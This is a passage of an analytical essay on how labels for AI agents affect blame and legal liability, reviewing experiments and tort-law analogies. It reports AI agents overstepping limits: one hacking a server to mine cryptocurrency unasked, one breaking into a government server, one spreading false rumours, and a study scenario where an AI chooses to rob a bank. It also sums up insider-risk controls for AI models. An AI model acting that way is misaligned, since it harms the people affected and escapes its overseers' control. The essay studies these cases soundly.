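The planted errors also limit the conclusions. Every draft in the experiment contained mistakes, so relying on ALEX-3 always hurt the result. In an office, a manager who checks a reliable agent less closely may be making sensible use of her time. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which reports field experiments in which people worked with AI partners that could edit text, choose images and send messages, takes a similar view of delegation. It predicts that handing work to an AI improves the result where the AI is good at the task, such as writing, but may not where its abilities are less certain, such as choosing pictures for an audience. It adds that delegating to an AI has fewer social drawbacks, since there is no relationship to protect. These experiments didn't change the label on finished work, so they can't settle whether the word "employee"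 matters. But they suggest why experience with agents might matter, since people who have worked beside one may have got used to handing things over.

The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment were judging themselves, and a manager has an obvious reason to prefer an account in which the mistake belongs to ALEX-3. A customer who loses money because of the faulty budget has no such reason, and might blame the manager more on learning that she supervised the AI and signed off on its work. The path model of blame left open whether employee framing would raise or lower the blame on a supervisor. This experiment offers weak evidence that it lowers the accountability supervisors assign to themselves, and no evidence about how others would judge them.

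### How the press reported the experiment

Many reports left out the main result, which was that the effects were confined to companies that list agents. For most of the managers, the name made almost no difference. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), in Fortune, states that people who got the AI employee's document found fewer errors and blamed the AI instead of themselves, but it does not mention this limit. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026), in MIT Technology Review, reports that people caught 18% fewer errors and concludes that "what's in a name matters. A lot."

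The journalists had some excuse, since the researchers' own publicity has the same omission. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) attributes the 18% drop, along with the 9-point and 8-point shifts in accountability, to a study of more than 1,200 managers. That is the number who answered the survey. The figures come from a comparison that involved about 60 managers with ALEX-3. (The March paper puts the fall in accuracy at 16%, and the percentage varies a little between accounts.)

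In the March paper, the experiment had no effect on managers' worry about losing their jobs. Fortune also reports that managers given an AI employee worried more about this and had less trust in how their company would use AI, but that link comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate or employee tended to have these worries. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) similarly gives a figure for managers who feel uncertain about their professional identity when leaders present AI as people. A company that talks about AI employees may also be cutting staff, which would worry managers regardless of what the company called the software.

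Two accounts are more careful. Krass says that the overall differences were not statistically significant before describing the subgroup, and HCAMag writes that the label "barely" changed anything for most managers. HCAMag also writes that only the group with a human employee got careful scrutiny, although the three groups' average accuracy in the March paper differed by no more than 0.003.

### AI models as insiders

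Comparing an AI to an employee does not have to make people more relaxed about it. In an October essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella argues that companies should treat advanced AI models the way they treat powerful insiders. In computer security, an insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, such as an accountant who can make payments. Even honest insiders are a risk, because they can make mistakes and attackers can trick them or steal their passwords.

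Nadella concludes from this that a company should give each model an identity, limit what it can access, and keep a tamper-proof record of what it does. No model should verify its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He also rejects the idea that responsibility can move to the AI or its supplier: "We simply can't outsource responsibility for what intelligence does on our behalf." *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella told an audience in Sydney the following month that every agent, like an employee, needs its own permissions and audit trail.

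So the employee comparison can support opposite conclusions, depending on which facts about employees people have in mind. We trust colleagues to do their part, and a manager who thinks of ALEX-3 as a colleague may leave the budget to it. But companies also limit employees' spending and cancel their access when they leave. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) used both ideas. It warned that agents could turn against the companies using them, but still predicted that successful organisations would "treat AI as a teammate, not a threat".

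The insider comparison has a weakness of its own. Human insiders stay honest largely because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and the accountability wedge is that an AI system has nothing comparable to lose. Nadella's recommendations avoid this problem because they all rely on controls outside the model rather than on deterrence. Those controls work whether or not the threat of consequences affects the model's behavior.

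Fuller's *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026) recommends, for much the same reasons, treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while humans remain responsible for oversight. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. The two disagree about whether the employee comparison is helpful, but a company could follow both sets of advice. Stoller's *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (2026) describes a chart that would track access to systems and authority to spend money as well as where agents fit in. Such a chart might make managers feel more accountable if it put an owner's name beside each agent, but less accountable if it showed an agent as a box labelled "ALEX-3".

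Nadella's essay gives advice, but nobody has tested whether managers who think of an AI as an insider check its work more carefully. Researchers could add two versions to the experiment with ALEX-3. In one, managers would read that ALEX-3 is an insider who can make mistakes or be compromised. In the other, they would read the same warning, but with ALEX-3 described as an AI tool. If both groups caught more errors than managers who read no warning, and by the same amount, the improvement would come from the warning, not from describing ALEX-3 as an insider.

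## Experiments that change how autonomous or human-like the machine is

The employee label seemed to matter only to managers who had reason to believe it. Other researchers have changed the machine itself, so that some people read about a simple device and others about one that plans or picks its own methods. These experiments mostly don't test metaphors, but they help explain how a metaphor could change blame. The metaphor might make the machine seem more able to plan and act, and this impression might then make people blame it more. The experiments on wording tested both steps at once and mostly found little, which leaves open which step failed. If the machine in the story really does more, people will almost certainly see it as more able to plan and act, so researchers can test whether that impression changes blame.

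The experiments can also show whether participants blame people less when they blame the machine more. None of them made participants divide a fixed amount of blame, so the method didn't force a person's rating to fall when the machine's rose.

### A robot or a machine in the same accident

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) came closest to an experiment on wording. In its first study, 145 people each read about eight accidents, four in which an "autonomous robot" injured someone and four in which a "machine" did. In one story, a metal rod that the robot (or machine) is moving goes through the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Nothing in the stories indicated how the device worked or whether it had chosen to do anything.

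Participants used seven-point scales to rate the device's agency, for instance whether it could exert self-control, and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how much blame a manager directly responsible for safety deserved. The robot label slightly raised the device's ratings, by 0.27 points for agency and 0.29 for blame. The manager's blame barely changed, rising by 0.03, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.15.

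A second study, with 143 people, found similar increases in agency (0.30) and blame (0.35). Participants also rated whether the device could feel anything, and these ratings were close to zero under both labels, so the extra blame did not come from people imagining it had feelings.

To estimate how much of the extra blame comes from perceived agency, one can multiply two numbers:

extra blame through agency = (rise in agency due to the label) × (rise in blame per point of agency)

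In the first study, the label increases blame partly through its effect on agency, which researchers call mediation. This indirect effect is 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.15, which is half of the total increase in blame.

The second number is weaker evidence because it is only a correlation. Dawtry and Callan randomly assigned the labels but couldn't do the same with people's impressions. Someone who had already decided to blame the robot might have credited it with self-control afterwards to justify the decision. Dawtry and Callan consider this unlikely because earlier research suggests that judgments about minds come before blame, but they did not test it.

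Their third study varied the robot's abilities directly. In it, 282 people read about an armed two-legged military robot, and half of them read about a more sophisticated model. The two models differed in their sensors, their ability to track targets and the amount of human oversight. In the scenario, the robot fires its machine gun during a raid on a terrorist's compound, in circumstances that are not fully clear, and a girl later dies of her wounds.

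Participants rated the more sophisticated robot higher than the simpler one on both agency (4.24 vs. 3.15) and blame (3.53 vs. 2.95). Blame rose by about half a point for each point of agency, which is close to the correlations in the first two studies and makes the mediation result more believable. People may also have blamed the more sophisticated robot more because they expected better of it. The commanding officer's blame was almost the same with the simpler robot (5.03) as with the more sophisticated one (5.02). The operator's blame fell from 4.90 to 4.73, which could easily be chance, though a study of this size can't rule out a true fall of about half a point.

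A metaphor for an AI agent would probably have an effect closer to that of the label than to that of the new abilities. The label "autonomous" raised perceived agency by about a quarter of a point, while the new abilities raised it by more than a point. The label also had an advantage over most metaphors, because it is a literal claim about what a device can do.

### An assistant that people call a tool

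In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people who call AI a tool still hold it more responsible than they would a simple tool such as a hammer. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

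After a crash, people assigned an active assistant 47 points more responsibility than an inactive one, and they assigned the driver 28 points less when the assistant was active. When the car avoided the crash, an active assistant got 137 points more and the driver got 43 less. People were therefore much more willing to give the AI credit than blame. In every version, they also agreed that the AI was a tool. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, although a voice is more human-like than vibration.

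In a follow-up study, 194 people read versions of the crash stories in which the warning system did not use AI. They assigned 14 points less responsibility to an active system than to an inactive one. Longin and colleagues conclude that people divide responsibility between a driver and a device only if the device is an AI.

This is convincing for the device but less so for the driver. With the ordinary warning system, the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the system was active. This fall was not significant in the researchers' regression, but their interval for it, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. It also overlaps with the interval for the fall with the AI assistant, about 17 to 38 points, and the researchers don't report a test of the difference between the two falls. Perhaps any working safety device makes a driver look less careless.

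The study is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people choose between "tool" and "coworker", because a person can sincerely choose "tool" and still hold the AI partly responsible for a crash. Longin and colleagues acknowledge that the word "assistant" may have encouraged participants to hold the AI responsible. They doubt it, because participants saw the system as a tool and treated the voice and the vibration alike.

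### The same act by a human and by a machine

Researchers can also study blame for machines by keeping the act the same and changing who performs it. In Stuart and Kneer's 2021 experiment, 513 people read about Jarvis, who looks after a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence. The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

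Participants hardly hesitated to say that a robot "knew" something, though Stuart and Kneer had expected them to. On the whole, they credited the robot with about as much knowledge and desire as the human and the company. When offered more cautious wording, such as "had information" about the pollution, they did not prefer it for the robot. The agent's knowledge also affected blame much more than the type of agent did. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4%.

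The robot still got somewhat less blame than the human in three of the four situations. Oddly, it got less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that after a real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible. If so, participants should have blamed the farming company more when Jarvis was a robot, but they rated only Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether they did. The later driving study found a similar pattern, in which people saw the AI as more responsible when things went well. A more ordinary explanation for that pattern is that people tend to see human advisers, too, as more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

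Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked people about decisions to release defendants on bail. They used records of real defendants in Florida and their scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program. In one study, 200 participants assessed advisers to a judge, and in the other, 194 assessed whoever made the decision. Each participant saw four cases with a human in the role and four with an AI program.

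Participants gave the AI and the human similar amounts of blame, causal responsibility and liability, but held the human more responsible for the job itself. They were more inclined to say that the human had the task, the authority, the necessary skills and an obligation to see the job done. These ratings differed by at least 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Participants' strongest demand of both the AI and the human was to justify their decisions.

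It is a little puzzling that participants blamed the AI and the human equally. In the path model, blame for an unintended harm depends on duty and ability, and participants saw less of both in the AI, so they should have blamed it less. Lima and colleagues point to causation, an earlier step in the model, because participants saw the AI and the human as equally strong causes. But in that model, causing a harm isn't enough for blame. A simpler explanation may be that blame and liability were rated low for both the AI and the human, lower than any other kind of responsibility, which left little room for a difference.

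The adviser study also didn't measure how much participants blamed the judge, who followed the advice in every case. So we can't tell whether bad advice from an AI excuses a judge more than bad advice from a colleague does. The same question matters for doctors and managers who rely on AI agents.

Newer work has found bigger gaps. In 2026, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their bank-hacking story, so that in some versions an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. These are the average blame ratings, out of 100, for a human and an AI in the same role:

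| Role | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders someone to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacks the bank on orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asks only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Is asked for money and chooses to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human got at least 20 points more blame in every role. The gap was widest for hacking on orders, perhaps because people think a human could have refused. Carro and Lagnado similarly suggest that people see humans as freer to depart from their instructions. Blame can also differ more for a deliberate crime than for a bail recommendation.

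According to Carro and Lagnado's review, Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found that people tended to hold AI more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, while Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed the two about equally in healthcare. Whether people hold a machine more responsible than a person seems to depend a lot on the situation.

### Why studies of automated cars disagree

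Edmond Awad worked on two studies of car crashes whose results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies made different comparisons. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) found that people blamed machines less than they blamed humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machines more.

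The cars in the 2018 study had a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. In the important case, a pedestrian is in the car's path. The main driver stays on course, the backup driver fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies, so both have made a mistake. The 786 participants in the first experiment rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility out of 100, and Awad and colleagues combined the two:

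| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A machine's rating was 10 to 15 points lower when its partner was a human rather than another machine, while a human's rating hardly depended on the partner. A second experiment included cars with a single driver. Driving alone, a human got 75.7 and a machine got 75.6. Sharing control with a machine reduced the human's rating by only 3 to 6 points, while sharing control with a human reduced the machine's by 16 to 27.

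In that second experiment, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it, and the figures for the machine combine both. So a company may well get some protection in crashes like these, but because people blame the human in the car rather than because they blame the machine. Awad and colleagues saw something similar after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which neither the driver nor the Autopilot system braked for a lorry. Much of the press attention went to a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence for it.

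When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. People therefore blame the machine less than the human only when both have made a mistake.

In Franklin and colleagues' two experiments, 198 and 317 people read several stories in which a car's only driver, either a human or a machine, makes a mistake and crashes. Some situations were simple and others complex, and the second experiment included unusual ones, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. Overall, people blamed the machine a few points more than the human for the same mistake. After reading the stories, they also rated the machine as more likely than the human to make a mistake. This is evidence against the idea that people blamed the machine more because they believed machines drive better, although the stories may have influenced the ratings.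 People may instead have blamed the machine more because they hold machines to a higher standard.

The two results are compatible, because a machine driving alone can get more blame than a human would in its place, and still get less when a human shares the mistake. They still disagree about machines driving alone, which got no more blame than humans driving alone in Awad and colleagues' second experiment. However, that crash was simple, since the driver could have swerved without hitting anyone. In Franklin and colleagues' second experiment, the difference between human and machine was also inconclusive for simple situations.

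Participants in Franklin and colleagues' study did not rate a manufacturer or a passenger, so the study can't show whether people who blamed the machine more blamed anyone else less. In the 2018 study, a person in a fully autonomous car still got about 30 points despite having no part in the driving.

People may also expect too much of a human who shares control with a machine. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Drivers who supervise a car for a long time stop paying attention to the road, and when the automation fails they may not have time to work out what is happening. That should reduce the blame, but the people judging the crash may not realise how little the driver could do. An employee who has to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day could be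 blamed in the same way for letting a harmful one through.

### When the AI chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado's studies from March 2026 are the most relevant to AI agents, because their AI system does something that agents have done. Besides the version where the user orders the AI to hack a bank, they wrote two that give it more freedom. In one, the user asks it to "generate money quickly" and it decides to hack the bank. In the other, the user only tells it about his political plans, and the AI concludes that money would give it more influence, then decides to steal some. Between 50 and 60 people read each version.

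| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hack | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points between the first two versions, probably mostly because his request changed rather than because blame moved to the AI. In the first version he is a criminal, and the story calls him "malicious". In the second he makes a vague request, for which he would deserve less blame no matter who robbed the bank. The versions with swapped roles support this explanation. When an AI instructed a human, the AI's blame was 31 points lower if it asked only for money than if it ordered the hack.

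The third version gives the AI much more independence than the second, but both ratings stayed the same. People may care mainly about who chose the crime, not how much else the AI decided for itself. Surprisingly, the user got almost 50 points for telling a chatbot about his political ambitions.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. The developer had either released the system knowing that it could attack banks, or failed to run the security tests that might have revealed this. Adding the developer hardly changed the blame on the AI but reduced the blame on the user, especially when the AI chose the hack itself. This is surprising because that version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him.

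Critics worry mainly that an autonomous AI will shield the company that made it from blame, and the study offers some evidence against this. Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the hack than when it followed orders, but their blame of the developer did not change reliably. It could have fallen for two reasons, since the AI was acting more independently and skipping tests is arguably less bad than ignoring their results.

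People may blame a user less when the AI is described as several parts. Carro and Lagnado also described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the hack, participants gave the tool an average blame rating of 79.3 and the language model 69.9. They gave the user 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the AI was a single system, although he had made the same request. The two versions come from separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned between them, and those in the later study were older on average (45, compared with 38). But when the researchers ran almost the same story about a single AI in two separate studies, the user's blame differed by only about 5 points, so differences between the samples probably don't explain a gap of 21. Many companies now sell agents as teams of specialised parts, and that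 description might lead people to blame the customer less.

These results may differ because a machine's autonomy does little to excuse people whose job was to prevent the harm, though none of the researchers tested this explanation. The safety manager, military operator, human backup driver and developer all had such a duty, and their blame fell little or not at all. The user who asked for money had no obvious duty to expect a bank robbery. The driver with the AI assistant fits this explanation less well, since drivers are supposed to avoid crashes, but that driver's rating also fell with an ordinary warning system.

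### Perceived threat and support for bans

Making an AI seem more autonomous could also make people more afraid of it or more supportive of regulation. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant". The autonomous version could switch itself on and choose its own goals, and once gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous version stayed off until someone switched it on. Some experiments also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel.

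In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised its average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100. People who read this description also saw more of a mind in Corion and showed more moral concern for AI in general, but they rated AI in general as only slightly more harmful. The effect on perceived harm was 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and, calculated from the published statistics, about 0.24 in the third and 0.11 in the fourth, the largest experiment. If such a big change in perceived autonomy has so little effect on how harmful AI seems, a metaphor that makes an AI agent seem slightly more independent should have even less.

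Autonomy did not affect support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that varied it. In the fourth experiment, with 1,451 people, the effect was close to zero, and an effect of much more than 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. Yet people who saw AI as more harmful were much more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. The small increase in perceived harm may not have been enough to affect support for bans, or people's general attitudes to AI may explain both opinions.

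Sentience had inconsistent effects. In the second experiment it increased both perceived harm and support for bans. In the third it left perceived harm unchanged and slightly reduced support for bans, and in the fourth it affected neither. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the launch of ChatGPT between the second and third experiments may have changed how people reacted. These mixed results are a poor basis for predicting how the public would respond to talk of AI with feelings.

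Two features of the experiments may have masked effects on participants' policy views. Participants read about one assistant but answered questions about AI in general, and learning that Corion can switch itself on gave them little information about other systems. The policy questions also had little to do with the story. One asked about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and even someone who found Corion alarming would have no particular reason to want that. A fairer test would have asked whether companies should have to keep an off switch for assistants like Corion.

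After the description, every participant read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. But the researchers did not measure whether participants blamed Corion or the boss.

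## Comparisons in law: products, employees, animals and dangerous activities

In the experiments, a comparison could change only people's opinions, but in a lawsuit it can decide who pays. If a judge agrees that an AI agent is enough like a product, an employee, an animal or dynamite, the rule for that thing applies to the agent, and each rule requires the victim to prove something different.

In an invented case, a photography studio pays a hosting company to store its archive. The host uses an AI agent, rented from a developer, to delete unused files. The agent misclassifies the archive as unused and deletes it along with the backups, costing the studio $40,000 in lost orders. The studio's contract with the host may limit what it can recover, but this section covers only tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts. The rules below are mostly American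 and vary between states, but the main rule on animals is English.

### A product or a tool

In everyday speech, calling an agent a tool leaves open whether to blame the person who used it or the company that made it. The studio can sue either, but under different rules.

Against the host, it would claim negligence. It has to show that the host owed it a duty of care and broke that duty, and that this caused its loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that a deployer can be negligent by choosing an agent unsuited to the task or by supervising it badly. To decide how much supervision is enough, courts can use a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

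cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose that having a person approve large deletions would cost the host $1,000 a year and would remove a 5% yearly chance of losing the studio's $40,000 archive. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, more than the approvals would cost, so the host was careless not to require them. If the chance was only 1%, the expected loss is $400 and the host was not careless, although the studio has lost just as much.

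The host might reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Herbosch argues that the host only had to foresee the general kind of harm, and wrongly deleting files is an obvious risk with an agent whose job is to delete files. This is similar to the earlier objection to Matthias's responsibility gap. But Herbosch was writing about systems limited to specific tasks, and concedes that the argument may fail for more capable ones. For example, when someone asks an agent for statistics on skin medicines, it is a less obvious risk that the agent will break into a government server.

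Causation may be harder to prove. Even a well-supervised agent makes mistakes, so the host can say that the archive might have gone anyway. Normally the studio must show that carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. If human approval would have caught this deletion only 40% of the time, the studio gets nothing. In a shorter article, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases, in which a patient can recover for a lost chance of a better outcome:

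damages = total loss × probability that the carelessness caused it

Under that rule the studio would get 0.4 × $40,000, or $16,000. The European Union considered but did not adopt a different solution, under which a court would presume the causal link once the victim had proved fault and harm.

The studio would bring a products liability claim against the developer. It would have to show that the agent is a product, that the developer sold it with a defect, and that the defect caused the loss. None of these is straightforward to show for rented software. Courts have traditionally treated products as physical things and have sometimes classed software as a service, though Herbosch expects them to accept AI agents as products.

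One bad deletion does not prove a defect. The studio would usually have to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent that keeps files in a recycling bin for 30 days, and show that without it the agent was not reasonably safe. Whether a design is defective largely depends on whether the developer acted reasonably, so the victim's task is harder than the usual summary of the law implies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) gives that summary, describing sellers as strictly liable for defective products, meaning liable however careful they were. Liability is much stricter for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its own design. Herbosch wants courts to put bad training data in that category, which would help the studio if bad data caused the deletion.

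A developer can also protect itself by warning of the risks. The warning generally has to reach the product's user but doesn't have to reach the person harmed, so warning the host that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong files could weaken a studio's claim even if the studio never saw the warning.

The biggest obstacle may be that products liability does not cover purely economic loss, and negligence law sometimes excludes it too. If a court decides that deleting the archive damaged no property and only cost the studio money, the claim against the developer fails even if the agent was plainly defective. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, argues that existing product and consumer law can do much to hold these companies liable while politicians debate new rules. His argument is more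 convincing for a physical injury than for a lost archive.

### An employee

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them with care. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If a human clerk had carelessly deleted the archive, the studio would have to prove that the clerk was careless, but not that the host was. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts could plausibly extend the rule to AI agents. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued for the analogy in a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*.

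The employee comparison is hard to apply because an employer is liable for a wrong the employee commits, and an AI agent is not a legal person who can commit one. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) accepts that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. It proposes that courts judge a program's behaviour by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people who use the program to that standard. On this view, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. The studio would then have to show only that a reasonably careful clerk would not have deleted the archive.

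Where a law requires proof of intention, Ayres and Balkin would presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. They argue that the law requires proof of a person's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. For example, a journalist who feared a lawsuit over every honest mistake might stop writing about politicians. A program doesn't fear lawsuits and has no liberty to lose, so this reason for requiring proof doesn't apply to it.

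However, they do not use the comparison with a human agent to decide the liability of everyone involved. When a chatbot makes up crimes and attributes them to someone, they compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and would hold its designers liable for negligent design. On this view, the studio could treat the same agent as both the host's employee and the developer's product.

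The employee rule also covers only what an employee does as part of the job. An agent that deletes too many files is doing its job badly, so the host would be liable. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked. An employer could plausibly argue that a human who did this was acting outside the job. It would be odd to let the host use the same excuse, since AI agents are known to sometimes do things nobody asked for, and the host chose to take that risk.

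Liability can also depend on control. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a principal who exercises less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for it. A company could then reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Kolt would prefer to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The host could have kept a backup that the agent couldn't reach, and the developer could have built in a recycling bin, so both would be candidates for liability.

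Kolt also doubts that agency law can control AI agents, since they don't necessarily care about losing pay or a job. Programming an agent to value its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. And when an AI agent fails, the cause is often incompetence rather than disloyalty. These are good reasons to doubt that the threat of a lawsuit would influence the agent, but they matter less to the studio, which needs somebody to pay for the archive.

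In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose using agency law only by analogy, as a list of problems for engineers to solve. One of their main tools is the API, the fixed set of commands one program can use to make requests of another. If the host's storage system had no command for deleting backups, the agent couldn't have deleted them through it, whatever it had concluded about the archive. Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a legal agent could lead to software having rights and shielding its owners from liability.

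### The Air Canada chatbot

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could get a discount that the airline then refused to give him. He took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected that argument and ruled in Moffatt's favor.

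A human at the help desk would not have improved the airline's position, because companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. For the defence to succeed, the chatbot would have had to be an independent party that happened to be on the airline's website, rather than a tool or an employee. Critics of human-like language suspect that companies want the public to see AI this way. The airline came close to arguing for this view in the dispute, but its defence failed.

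The decision concerned one small claim and does not bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, and an agent that booked the flight and chose the fare would have looked a little more like a separate actor. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the answer would still be the same, because the airline had put the program in the place of a person.

### An animal

Animals act for themselves and can't pay for what they break, so people have had a long time to work out who should pay instead. In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 separates dangerous species from the rest. The keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if that tiger had always been gentle and the keeper had locked the cage. With an ordinary species such as the dog, a keeper who was not careless is liable only if, roughly, the animal had some unusual characteristic that made the harm likely or severe, and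 the keeper knew about it. (A characteristic that dogs show only at particular times, such as when guarding puppies, can also count.)

Krook suggests a new law on this model that would treat the user of an AI agent as its keeper. Dangerous species might include agents with known criminal tendencies, agents without safeguards, or freely available models that nobody has tested by trying to make them misbehave. The studio would have to prove that the host was the agent's keeper and that the agent was of a dangerous kind, but not that the host had been careless. It could be hard to say who the keeper is, though, because the host gave the agent its task but the agent may have been running on the developer's computers the whole time.

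Krook also raises the serious objection that an agent may never have done anything dangerous before and that, if agents go wrong at random, a user cannot know that this one will. This objection holds only if liability depends on what the keeper knew. Krook writes as if it does for dangerous species too, but under the 1971 Act the keeper's knowledge matters only for ordinary species. If Parliament declared that every agent able to delete files without approval was dangerous, the host could not excuse itself by saying that its own agent had behaved perfectly for a year.

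That leaves Parliament with the same problem, because it would have to decide in advance which agents are dangerous. It can do this for tigers because they have changed little in thousands of years. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the same model can behave differently when a customer gives it new instructions or access to another system.

A classification that Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has developed with colleagues partly avoids this difficulty. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how domesticated, meaning how far somebody controls them and answers for them:

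| Type | Danger | Responsible owner | Weinstock's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pitbull | High | Yes | Military AI |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

For Weinstock, access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. A dog's ability to do harm is innate, but an agent can do only as much damage as its access allows, and a company can check that access before anything goes wrong. The host's agent is like a pitbull because it can erase everything, including the backups. Without that permission it would be closer to a Pomeranian, even if it was just as likely to misjudge which files were unused. Judging the danger by the access a company has granted doesn't work for an agent that breaks into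 other systems, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case.

The classification is better at identifying whom to sue than at settling what the victim has to prove. It also leaves the victims of foxes and wolves with nobody to sue. Weinstock expects some agents to end up like these animals, for instance because thousands of agents have passed a task down a chain until nobody can trace the result to a person, or because someone set an agent running and forgot about it. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry its owner's identity, as a dog does on its collar. He also raises the possibility of letting people sue an AI system itself, much as they sue corporations.

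Ownerless agents may be rarer than the comparison with wolves implies because, unlike a wolf, an agent needs a computer, which somebody usually owns and pays to run. Ayres and Balkin would make people liable for hosting a program for others to use if a reasonable person would know that it could cause harm and they had not made it reasonably safe. If an agent seemed to have no owner, the person running the computer would be an obvious first candidate for liability.

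Kate Darling, who studies robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broader case for comparing robots to animals in her book *The New Breed* (2021). She argues that comparing robots to humans makes people think of them as replacements for human workers and as possible culprits. She considers animals a better model because people have used them for centuries as partners with different abilities, such as oxen for ploughing and pigeons for carrying messages. People have also usually held owners responsible for the harm their animals do. But medieval courts sometimes put pigs themselves on trial for killing children, which Darling treats as a warning against blaming robots.

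Her argument is strong on responsibility, since it allows for a machine that acts on its own initiative without blaming the machine. It fits today's agents less well because, unlike an ox, they can be told what to avoid. The host could have told its agent in plain English never to touch a paying customer's archive. The agent might not have obeyed, but failing to give the instruction would be a fault on the host's part that has no real counterpart in keeping oxen.

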